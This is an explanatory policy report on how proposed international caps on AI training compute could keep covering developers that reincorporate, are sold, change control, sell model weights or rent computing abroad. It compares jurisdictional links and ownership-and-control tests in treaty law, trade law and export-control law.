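# How international limits on AI training compute can reach developers that change owner, control or country

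## What a compute agreement binds and how a developer can move out of its reach

An international agreement on training compute would be a treaty in which states promise to limit how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. No such treaty was in force in December 2026. Since 2023 researchers and campaigners have published several drafts, most of which borrow numerical ceilings, a duty to declare equipment, and inspections from arms control. The drafts would bind states, but companies do most of the training they aim to limit. A company can change its owner, its place of registration or the country where it rents computers, and each change can weaken a particular state's control over it.

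### Training compute and thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, gives the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 989 trillion operations per second. A thousand H100s running at half that speed would need a little over three weeks to perform 10²⁴ operations, a one followed by 24 zeros. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations.

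A compute threshold is the amount of training compute at which a legal rule starts to apply. Above it, a developer may have to report a training run, let inspectors watch it, or not carry it out.

The case for regulating compute is that models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, a pattern called scaling laws, and more capable models can do more damage. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most use a compute threshold to pick out the models worth examining and leave the judgement of danger to later tests. Compute is also easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so a government can find, withhold and count them, whereas there is no agreed unit for the quality of a dataset or the ingenuity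 of an algorithm. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models with "systemic risk", and an executive order of President Biden's required reports above 10²⁶. Most treaty proposals start lower, between 10²¹ and 10²⁵.

A compute threshold relies on the correlation between training compute and capability, but the scaling laws that describe it summarise past observations and may not hold in future. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, by about a factor of three each year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations now would need about a ninth of that in two years, and an unrevised threshold would allow steadily stronger models. Relocation would also become easier, because more countries could host a restricted run that needed fewer chips, and a developer would give up less by moving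 to one of them.

### The main proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that each state prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes, and regulate developers from 10²¹ FLOP upward. The parties would review the ban's threshold every year in Geneva and negotiate an enforcement agency later.

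Scholefield and colleagues ended their review by proposing a softer design, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in March 2025. Crossing its compute threshold would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and internal governance. A network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

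The MIRI draft, from November 2025, is the most elaborate and the most severe of the three. It would ban large training runs, track chips, restrict research, and put an executive council in charge, with the United States and China each holding a veto. The draft concedes that the political will for this does not exist, and it describes a staged version that could start with transparency measures.

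Other proposals differ mainly in how much they leave to national law. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would start with domestic rules tied to compute. An international agency would harmonise and monitor those rules, and a separate agreement on chips would back them. ICT4Peace (2026) would limit binding rules to extreme risks from systems above a combined threshold of compute and capability. It adds that such a regime will not attract broad support unless the same agreement gives states access to the technology. Developers could move to any state that stays out. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on how developers build and release frontier models.

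The drafts count compute differently. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, which, read literally, leaves out the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that developers now use for most large-scale training. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, and they include the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the first round of training. If two member states wrote these definitions into their laws, a developer could gain as much by choosing between them as by escaping the threshold.

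### From the treaty to the developer

Both full treaty texts, Miotti's and MIRI's, impose their duties on states. Under Miotti's draft, each party "undertakes to prohibit" the banned systems, and a later article makes each party responsible for regulating the developers active under its jurisdiction. In one sentence, civilian developers "will be required" to share evidence of dangerous work, but governments would have to impose that requirement. Under the MIRI draft, each party likewise promises not to permit oversized runs by entities within its jurisdiction.

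The treaty therefore commits the state, whose legislature or regulator turns that commitment into a statute, a licence condition or a criminal offence. This national law binds the developer as far as the state has power over it. If a developer trains too large a model, it breaks national law but not the treaty, which only the state can break, for example by never passing the law or by failing to enforce it. The oversight network in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would also depend on national law, since an institute can halt a training run only where some national law authorises it to do so.

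The legal link is the fact that gives a state power over a developer. The company may be registered in the state, have its headquarters or computers there, belong to the state's citizens or rely on the state's technology. If that link disappears, the treaty remains intact but no longer covers the developer.

A developer that moves from one party to another remains under the agreement but is supervised by a different state. A move to a non-party, a state that has not accepted the agreement, is more serious. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Under Article 35, a provision obliges a third state only if the parties intend it to and that state accepts the obligation expressly and in writing. A third state's silence therefore does not count as acceptance, however important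 the treaty's aim.

A government can accept a treaty's limits without joining it. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it has said it is bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest that a compute agreement could treat Taiwan the same way. They also note that India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed the NPT, acquired nuclear weapons, as did North Korea, which signed and then left. Under Miotti's draft, states would report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, which can bind every UN member, though any of its five permanent members can veto its decisions.

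Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They guessed that a US–China agreement without worldwide enforcement would hold until the next closest actor caught up, probably a couple of years later. These rough figures assume that those outside the pause or agreement start from where they already stand. A frontier developer that moved to one of their countries with its staff and models would shorten the wait, perhaps by a lot.

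A state's refusal to join the treaty limits its own obligations, but parties can still make laws that apply to people and companies abroad. International law separates the power to legislate from the power to enforce. A state may attach legal consequences to conduct outside its borders if it has a sufficient connection with that conduct, such as the nationality of the person responsible. However, its officials may not arrest, search or seize in another state's territory without permission. The classic authority is the *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice (1927). A party could therefore make it a crime for its citizens to train an oversized model in a non-party state, but it would have to wait until they or their money came within its reach to enforce that law.

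Large states object when others apply treaties to their nationals without their consent. The International Criminal Court claims jurisdiction over citizens of non-parties for crimes committed on a party's territory. In November 2026 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia, none of which has joined the court, issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. The declaration, quoted in JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue ‘peace declaration’ at historic summit*, stresses "the principle of state consent" and warns the court not to abuse its jurisdiction. A compute agreement that claimed jurisdiction over foreign developers in a similar way would probably meet the same objection from the United States and China, and it could hardly work without them.

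### Six ways to move

Suppose a developer has its registration, owners, staff and data centre in state A, which is a party to the agreement, while state B is not. The table sets out six ways in which the developer, or the people behind it, can weaken A's control. Selling model weights and renting computers abroad are not strictly restructurings, since the company itself doesn't change, but they can defeat a compute limit just as well.

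| Move | Example | Legal fact that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reincorporation | The company gives up its registration in A and registers in B, while its offices stay put | Place of incorporation |
| Sale of the company | A group from B buys all the shares, and the company remains registered in A | Ownership, and with it the ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain) |
| Change of control without a sale | An investor from B who holds a fifth of the shares obtains, by contract, the right to appoint most of the directors | Control; the shareholdings stay the same |
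| Sale of model weights or other assets | The company sells a copy of a trained model to a firm in B | Who possesses the model, and where |
| Spin-off with migrating staff | Half the researchers resign and found a new company in B, with a licence to the old code | The legal identity of the developer, and the place of work |
| Renting computing abroad under the same owner | The company trains its next model remotely, in a data centre in B | The territory on which the training takes place |

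These examples are invented, but governments have already acted against two of the moves. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* mentions that Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of an AI agent. On renting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department took steps on 16 November 2026 to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Both governments used national powers, and no treaty obliged them to act.

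Reincorporating abroad changes fairly little on its own, because the laboratory, engineers and chips are still in A, where officials can enter the premises with a warrant. If the company instead stays in A and rents computing power abroad, A can still order it to stop and fine it if it refuses, but A cannot inspect the machines and may not learn of the run in time. A change of control is harder to notice than either move, because the register of shareholders stays the same.

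Selling weights raises a different problem, because whoever holds a model's weights, the numbers set by training, has the product of all the computation that went into it. Miotti's ban extends to the transfer and possession of any system above the threshold. But the training article of the MIRI draft applies to training runs, with a separate limit for further training of an existing model, so a rule on selling a lawfully trained model has to come from somewhere else.

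In a spin-off, the people leave while the old company remains entirely under A's law. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can contribute to the research their proposal would restrict, which is few enough that losing one good team matters. A keeps a link to the emigrants who are its citizens, but not to the foreigners among them, who may be many.

A developer can combine these moves. It might register in B one year, take on an investor there the next and open a second laboratory the year after. Each step could appear harmless under a rule that depends on a single fact.

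### US–China talks as of December 2026

The United States and China are home to most frontier developers, so their two governments largely decide how much of the industry an agreement would cover. They are holding talks on AI, but there is no public record of them discussing a limit on training compute. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in late September that the first round had just taken place. During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments promised another exchange by November and agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' wording, which matches closely except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred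 name for AI. Trump also told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but even it depends on each government binding developers through domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, that each government would need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on which incidents to pass on.

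Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". A drafter can do little with spoken statements like these because they contain no threshold and no duty to pass a law. Press accounts of the meeting do not make clear whether officials held the round of dialogue due that month.

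On 3 December, The Korea Times reported that a fourth meeting of the year was days away (*US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). The plan in September had been to meet at the G20 summit in Florida. Expectations for a treaty are low. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, sees little hope for now that the two countries will accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, and proposes an international standards body instead. If he is right, the rules that follow developers across borders will for some time be national ones, like the chip restrictions of November.

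## Choosing the legal link between a developer and a party state

Most draft compute treaties oblige each party to control the developers within its jurisdiction, but they don't specify what places a developer within that jurisdiction. A drafter can choose from seven links: where the developer's computers are, where it is registered, where its managers work, who owns or controls it, the nationality of its staff and directors, whose technology it uses, and where it sells its models. International law supports some of these links much better than others, and some are easier for a developer to shed.

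### How far a state's laws may reach abroad

The *Lotus* judgment of 1927 arose from a collision on the high seas off Lesbos. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt*, and eight Turkish nationals died. After the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law allowing it to try a foreigner for an act aboard a French ship. Turkey replied that it could hold the trial unless a rule forbade it.

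The judges split equally, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The Permanent Court barred states from enforcing their laws on one another's territory without permission, but it left them wide discretion to apply those laws in their own courts to people, property and acts abroad. It also noted that courts in many countries treat an offence as committed at home if one of its elements, especially its effects, occurred there. The deaths had occurred on the Turkish ship, which the Court treated like Turkish territory.

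If engineers in state A launch and supervise a training run on chips in state B, A can claim that part of the conduct took place on its territory, even though all the computation happened in B. This is probably the most useful argument a drafter can take from *Lotus*, because it gives A a territorial claim over rented computing for as long as the people who direct the run stay in A.

The judgment gives less secure support to claims without any such connection. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* rejected the premise that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, and later state practice has moved some way towards that view. Governments now usually justify applying their laws abroad by naming a recognised link, such as territory, nationality or national security. States have also reversed the judgment's specific result by treaty. Under Article 97 of the UN Convention on the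 Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the accused officer's own state may prosecute after a collision on the high seas.

The effects doctrine allows a state to regulate foreign conduct because of its consequences at home. It developed mainly in competition law. The *Alcoa* case of 1945 concerned Aluminum Limited, a Canadian company that the American producer Alcoa had set up in 1928 to take over its properties abroad, and which had joined a cartel with European producers. A US appeals court held that American law covered foreigners' agreements made abroad if they were meant to affect US imports and did, so it covered Aluminum Limited despite the company's Canadian registration. German competition law later adopted an effects test. In *Intel* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice accepted jurisdiction where the effects within the EU are foreseeable, immediate and substantial.

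The effects doctrine fits training badly. A cartel raises prices in the importing country, but an oversized model sitting in a data centre in B has not yet affected A, and the harm the treaty is meant to prevent may never happen. State A could instead invoke the protective principle, which lets a state punish foreigners for acts abroad against its security or vital interests, such as forging its currency. But governments accept that principle only for a short list of offences, which does not include training a model. The effects doctrine becomes more useful once somebody sells or uses the model in A.

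### Which state a company belongs to

In *Barcelona Traction*, the International Court of Justice (1970) held that only a company's national state may bring a claim for a wrong done to the company. Barcelona Traction was registered in Canada and supplied electricity in Catalonia through subsidiaries. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and its property was then sold off. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who by Belgium's count held 88 per cent of the capital. The International Court dismissed the claim because the company's national state was Canada, even though Canada had stopped pressing the matter years before.

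The Court applied the traditional rule that a company's national state is the one under whose law it is incorporated and where it has its registered office. It acknowledged that some governments protect a company only if its management, its centre of control or a substantial part of its ownership is also in their country, but it found no generally accepted test of "genuine connection". Barcelona Traction had real ties to Canada, however. It had kept its accounts and share registers there, its board had met there for many years, and the connection had lasted half a century. For shell companies without such ties, the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, proposed an exception in 2006. If foreigners control a company that has no substantial business where it is registered, and its management and financial control are both in one other state, that other state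 would count as its national state.

*Barcelona Traction* strongly supports incorporation as one link between a developer and a state, but it does not establish that a developer which reincorporates in B answers only to B. The case concerned diplomatic protection, the right of a government to claim against another government for an injury to its national. A single claimant makes sense there, since Spain would otherwise have faced several governments over the same loss. Regulation is different, because a company registered in one country and operating in another ordinarily has to obey the laws of both. Belgium had also argued that the Spanish bankruptcy court lacked jurisdiction over a Canadian company, but the International Court of Justice decided the case without ruling on that point.

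A regulator can more directly use the Court's observation that national laws disregard a company's separate personality to stop people evading legal obligations, and that international law may do the same in exceptional cases. Its example was the enemy-property legislation of the two world wars, under which governments considered who owned a company, even one with their own nationality. Judge Fitzmaurice voted with the majority, but in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice* (1970) he would have gone considerably further in limiting the exclusive role of the company's own government.

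### Places: computing, registration and headquarters

A party state can regulate computing that takes place on its territory, which is the least disputed basis of jurisdiction. State A may regulate every run on chips inside its borders, even if their owner or tenant comes from a non-party, and its officials can enter the building. Finding and monitoring the chips is harder. Scher and colleagues would give each party 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into declared facilities, and would require an updated register every 90 days. They think intelligence services can probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

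A link based on where the training run takes place no longer applies once the run moves abroad, and a developer can rent foreign computing without relocating any employees. A run can also be split between states. If half of the operations take place in state A and half in state B, each half might fall below the threshold, so the rule should count the whole run in any state where part of it occurs.

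Place of incorporation is the easiest link to apply, because an official only has to consult a register. A state creates the companies on its register and can impose duties on them that apply anywhere in the world, including when they use rented chips in B. It can also fine them or strike them off. But registration is nearly as easy to change as it is to check. A developer can even keep its existing registration and found a subsidiary in B to do the training, because the subsidiary is legally a separate company with B's nationality.

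A developer can move its headquarters less easily than its place of incorporation, since senior people would have to move, or at least make their decisions elsewhere. Many continental European legal systems have long tied a company to its real seat, the place of its central administration. British tax law took a similar approach in *De Beers* (1906), when the House of Lords treated a South African company as resident in Britain because its directors exercised the real control from London. But the location of a headquarters can be hard to prove. An official must establish from minutes, travel records and emails where people take the important decisions, and a board that meets by video may have no obvious place of management. A rule can reduce this burden by accepting either incorporation or headquarters as the link. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, for example, covers companies that are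 organised under American law or have their principal place of business in the United States.

### People: owners, staff and directors

A link based on ownership or control lets a state disregard a company's separate legal identity, which makes it the obvious choice for reaching foreign subsidiaries. States have used it readily in wartime. In *Daimler* (1916), the House of Lords held that an English-registered tyre company could have enemy character because Germans controlled it. Its use in peacetime is more contested. US regulations on the Cuban embargo apply to companies worldwide that Americans own or control, and US allies have objected to this for decades, some by passing blocking statutes.

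A state can also use control to reach a subsidiary's foreign parent. In the *Dyestuffs* cases of 1972, the European Court of Justice upheld a fine on ICI, a British company, before Britain had joined the European Communities. ICI's subsidiaries inside the Communities had followed its instructions on prices, so the Court attributed their conduct to the parent. The same reasoning would help state A reach a group from B that buys A's developer, provided that the developer stays in A and takes orders from its new owner. If the parent trains its own model in B without involving the subsidiary, there is no conduct in A to attribute to it. The main difficulties with a control link are tracing chains of ownership and side agreements, and choosing the percentage that counts as control, which the next section discusses.

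The nationality of staff and directors is a well-established basis for criminal law, and two treaties show how to turn it into an obligation. Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids to states. It must back this ban with criminal penalties and extend them to acts committed anywhere by "natural persons, possessing its nationality", which leaves out companies. If a compute treaty copied the clause unchanged, state A would have to punish its citizens for helping with an oversized run in state B, but would have no express duty to punish a company registered in A that organised the run.

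The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 covers companies more fully, but its rule on nationality is weaker. Parties must make it an offence to bribe foreign officials, make companies liable too, and claim jurisdiction when any part of the offence takes place on their territory. Article 4 requires a state to prosecute its nationals for bribery abroad only if its law already allows it to prosecute nationals for offences committed abroad, a condition that accommodates countries whose criminal law is mainly territorial. Each party must also review whether its basis for jurisdiction is effective, and Article 5 forbids investigators and prosecutors to be influenced by national economic interest. A compute treaty would need a rule like Article 5 at least as much, because a government may be reluctant to prosecute the company on which its lead in AI depends. Enforcement of the convention has been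 uneven, and the United States has brought a large share of the cases.

Nationality is one of the few links that still apply when researchers leave to found a company in B, but a team with many foreign members may be able to continue without A's citizens. A prosecutor also has to show what each person knew and did, and may have to wait years for a suspect to return. The nationality of directors adds little, since shareholders can quickly replace a board.

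### Technology and markets

The origin of the technology is the weakest link in law but one of the strongest in practice. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, on the ground that they were using American technology under licence. The European Communities protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that international law had no rule making them a basis for jurisdiction over people abroad. The United States withdrew the measures within months, but it has kept and widened similar controls on chips through what it calls the foreign direct product rule. These controls work even where American officials cannot go, because a supplier can refuse delivery and a buyer who breaks the conditions risks losing the next generation of hardware.

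Few states have this power. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines they require. A party with no place in this supply chain cannot use the technology link, and for those that can, the link may weaken as China builds its own supply chain. Applying the link means licensing exports and checking what happens to each shipment afterwards, which is expensive for both governments and sellers.

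Sale into a party's market has a firmer legal basis, because the state is regulating what enters its own territory. The clearest working example is the EU's AI Act, which applies under Article 2 to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are established. Article 54 requires most providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market, so that the authorities have a contact there. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

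This rule covers a developer anywhere in the world if it wants European customers. But the duties depend on a sale, while a compute cap is meant to stop the training run before there is anything to sell. A company that trains a model in B and uses it only for its own research there has placed nothing on the EU market. Market size also matters, because developers will accept a lot of paperwork to sell to several hundred million Europeans but might withdraw from a small country that demanded as much.

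Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal that applies the same pressure to states. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulation met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A developer that moved to an uncertified country would lose its markets in certified countries, and no regulator would have to prove a link to that company.

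### Jurisdiction wording in the draft treaties

Three proposals introduced in the previous section handle the choice of link in different ways, and none of them handles it fully.

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a general rule. In Article I each party prohibits the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", and in Article IV it promises not to permit oversized runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Article II defines twenty terms, but not "entity" or "jurisdiction". The words "borders and jurisdictions" suggest that jurisdiction extends beyond territory, perhaps to companies and citizens abroad. A government could argue for a narrower reading because Article V uses the same word for chip clusters, which are physical things in particular places. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text that accompanies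 the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replaces the two-power council with a fifteen-member one but keeps the jurisdiction wording. Its drafters say they are not well versed in international law, so the phrase may not reflect a settled theory of jurisdiction.

The difference matters most for rented computing. When a company registered in A trains in B, the wide reading requires A to stop it, because the company is still an entity within A's jurisdiction, while the narrow reading does not. Neither reading covers a new company that emigrants from A set up in B, or the sale of a lawfully trained model to a firm there. The ban would still apply to a developer that reincorporated, was sold or came under new control, as long as its laboratory and computers stayed in A.

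Article VIII of the same draft prohibits parties from assisting banned research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it. The commentary gives the example of a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in another to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states is responsible for the part that happens under its authority. The training ban has no equivalent clause, but a drafter could add one using Article VIII's list of forms of assistance.

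Miotti's central ban has no jurisdiction clause. The parties undertake to prohibit oversized systems, but the article does not specify whose systems or where. One could read this as a promise to use every power that international law allows. A cautious government would more likely legislate only for its own territory, and it could cite Article XI, which makes it responsible for developers who act "under said State Party's jurisdiction". On that territorial reading, the draft would not cover rented computing abroad or the spin-off in B. Because the draft covers transfer, it would apply to the sale of a banned model from A, but not to the sale of one trained just below the threshold.

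Another gap is in Miotti's definition of a whistleblower, which covers only someone who reports to the state where the dangerous work takes place or to a trusted international agency. It would exclude an engineer in A who told A's regulator about a secret run in B. The engineer could not report to the proposed agency at first, because it would not exist when the treaty took effect. Extending the definition to cover reports to any party to the treaty would solve this.

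The Conditional AI Safety Treaty lists recommendations rather than treaty articles, and it does not specify which state's developers each party must audit. It makes the parties responsible for enforcement, including pauses, and would have governments impose know-your-customer checks on cloud providers "within their borders". A developer that rents from a provider in B would avoid those checks, and would also avoid the audits if A's law applied only to models trained in A. The spin-off in B would avoid both. The recommendations also do not regulate the sale of a model that has already passed its audits. Scholefield and colleagues add that a national safety institute may be able to run its most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction. If a developer moved from one party to another, the first party's institute would depend on the second's results, which is why they want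 the institutes to recognise each other's work.

### Which links survive each move

The table compares the seven links across the six moves described in the previous section. The developer starts with its registration, owners, staff and computers in state A, and it sells its models there. Each entry shows whether A still has that link to whoever trains or holds the model immediately after the move.

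| Link | Reincorporation in B | Sale to a group from B | Change of control | Sale of weights to B | Spin-off with staff in B | Renting computing in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the computing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Place of incorporation | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Headquarters | Yes | At first | At first | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership or control | Yes | No | Ownership only | No | If A's citizens own it | Yes |
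| Nationality of staff and directors | Yes | Staff | Staff | No | A's citizens only | Yes |
| Origin of the technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the chips or code come from A |
| Sale into A's market | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the buyer sells in A | If it sells in A | If it sells the model in A |

The technology link is weaker than it looks in the table. It holds only if A either makes the relevant chips or has an export law that covers model weights and training code, and if other states tolerate the claim. Most parties could not rely on these conditions.

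Location, incorporation and headquarters work well together because at least two of them still apply after any move in which the original company keeps training models. A developer could escape a rule based only on location by renting computing abroad, or one based only on incorporation by changing its registration. To escape a rule that used all three, it would have to move its registration, its managers and its computing, and moving the computing should attract attention even if changing the registration does not. All three links fail when researchers found a new company or a foreign firm buys the weights. The drafter then has to rely on nationality, technology and the market, each of which addresses only part of the problem.

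### Combining links and sorting out overlapping claims

A rule that combines several links can require all of them or any one of them. The International Law Commission's exception for shell companies requires all of its conditions to be met, which suits a test meant to identify a single state of nationality. A compute cap needs to apply when any one link exists, so that it still covers a developer that has cut some of its ties. The core clause might oblige each party to prohibit a training run above the cap if any part of the run takes place on its territory, or if the developer is registered, managed or controlled from there.

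Some legal links can support stricter duties than others. Territory and incorporation can support an outright ban, with inspections and heavy fines. Nationality fits a narrower criminal offence of knowingly taking part in a banned run, because a duty based on nationality falls on individuals, some of whom may not know how large the run is. A technology link can support licence conditions, and a market link can support disclosure before sale. Other states have less reason to object if a state uses a weak link to impose only a modest duty.

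If the agreement accepts more than one kind of legal link, several parties could claim the same developer. A company registered in one state and managed from another, with its chips in a third, could face three regulators, three sets of audits and perhaps three prosecutions. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because international law has no general rule that assigns each company to one regulator or stops one country from trying a defendant whom another has already tried. Multinational companies already comply with overlapping tax, competition and bribery laws, at considerable expense.

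The overlap does little harm to the ban itself. If all the parties use the same threshold and count operations in the same way, a developer that obeys one prohibition has obeyed the others. The overlap causes problems with permits, inspections and access to confidential data, where one government may demand what another forbids. The treaty can deal with these by having every linked party keep the duty to prohibit while one of them leads supervision. It could give the lead first to the party where the chips are, since its inspectors can enter the building, then to the party where the managers work, and last to the party where the developer is registered. If the leading state failed to act within a fixed time, the next would take over.

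Parts of this arrangement have precedents. When several parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention have jurisdiction over the same offence, they must consult, if one of them requests it, on which is best placed to prosecute. This duty is weak because the talks may end without agreement. The EU's AI Act goes further by giving the Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models, so that a provider does not face 27 national authorities over the same duties. Scher and colleagues would instead require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site for any permitted run above 10²² FLOP, even if the site were in neither country. Rivals that distrust each other may prefer two supervisors to one, even if this is inconvenient for the developer.

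Having too few states claim jurisdiction over a developer would be worse than having too many. If each party's law relied on a single link, and the parties chose different ones, a developer could arrange its registration, management and computing so that every government could plausibly regard it as another's responsibility. Overlapping claims can lead to duplicate audits, which cost money, but the parties can agree to reduce them later. They have no similar remedy for a training run that exceeded the limit when none of them was obliged to stop it. Rules on which state's claim takes priority can settle disputes only among parties. A non-party with ties to the developer has not agreed to those rules, and it may order the developer to ignore the other states.

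## Writing an ownership and control test

A rule that covers any developer controlled from a party's territory works only if officials can agree on what control means. State A needs a definition to tell whether a company in B belongs to one of A's developers, in which case A must stop it from training an oversized model. A also needs one to tell whether a group from B has gained power over a developer still registered and working in A. The US Affiliates Rule offers a detailed example, although the US government wrote it for a different purpose, to extend a blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

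### From the share register to the controller

An official would start with the developer's direct owners. A share register shows who holds how many shares, but the official also needs the terms of each class, because classes can differ in voting rights, claims on profits and rights to appoint directors. The official would also list options, warrants and loans that can convert into shares. Each ownership percentage needs a date and a note of which shares it counts, since it is hard to interpret without them.

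The official should next trace each corporate owner to its own shareholders, and continue until the chain ends in a person, a government, a foundation or an ultimate parent with no majority owner. Chains branch and cross borders, and some pass through countries that publish nothing about shareholders. The official should record where a branch can't be traced further, because leaving it out would make the remaining owners look more important than they are.

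Then the official decides whose stakes count and adds them up. The Affiliates Rule counts only owners on a government list. A compute agreement could instead count every investor from a non-party, but that would overstate the influence of investors that don't coordinate, such as unconnected pension funds.

The last step is to look for control without ownership. The evidence is in shareholders' agreements, the company's articles, loans and cloud contracts, any of which may let an outsider appoint directors, veto a budget or decide where the company trains its models. Competent officials may disagree at this step because it needs judgement, whereas the earlier steps need mostly documents and arithmetic.

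### The Affiliates Rule

The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them controlled American products. Until September 2025, the restrictions covered a listed company and its branches, but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore set up a new firm and order through it until the department discovered that firm and listed it too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, covers such firms automatically.

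The rule applies to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. A supplier must treat that company as it would treat the listed owner. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if they come from the owner with the smaller stake. The rule also extends restrictions listed under one country to every foreign country. Previously, restrictions that the department had listed under China usually did not apply to a Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia, but under the new rule they do.

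A committee drawn from several departments can adjust the result. It can exempt an affiliate that poses no significant risk of passing goods to its owner, or list a company below the 50 per cent line by name if specific facts justify that. It adds names by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove or modify an entry, which makes restrictions easier to impose than to lift.

The screening company Kharon explains that listing a company affects its subsidiaries but not its unlisted parent. The rule also does not cover a sister company that the same parent owns. This would be a serious gap in a compute agreement, because a group whose listed laboratory had trained an oversized model could train the next one in a new sister company. A drafter who borrows the rule should extend it up to the parent that directed the run, and from there down to the parent's other subsidiaries.

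US companies are exempt, even if a listed party owns all of their shares. That is understandable in an export rule, which governs what leaves the country or changes hands abroad. But if state A copied the exemption, its ownership test would not cover a domestic developer bought by a group from state B, and officials would not learn from the test that control had changed.

The most useful part to copy is the duty to resolve unknown ownership, because without it the companies with the most obscure ownership would get the easiest treatment. A supplier that knows a listed party holds a stake in a customer, but not how large the stake is, must find out, obtain a licence or identify an exception that applies before shipping. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls this situation Red Flag 29. A licence application must name the listed owners, describe the supplier's inquiries and explain why they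 failed. Liability is strict, so a supplier that ships to a covered company without a required licence breaks the rule even if it did not know who owned the company, though its knowledge affects the penalty.

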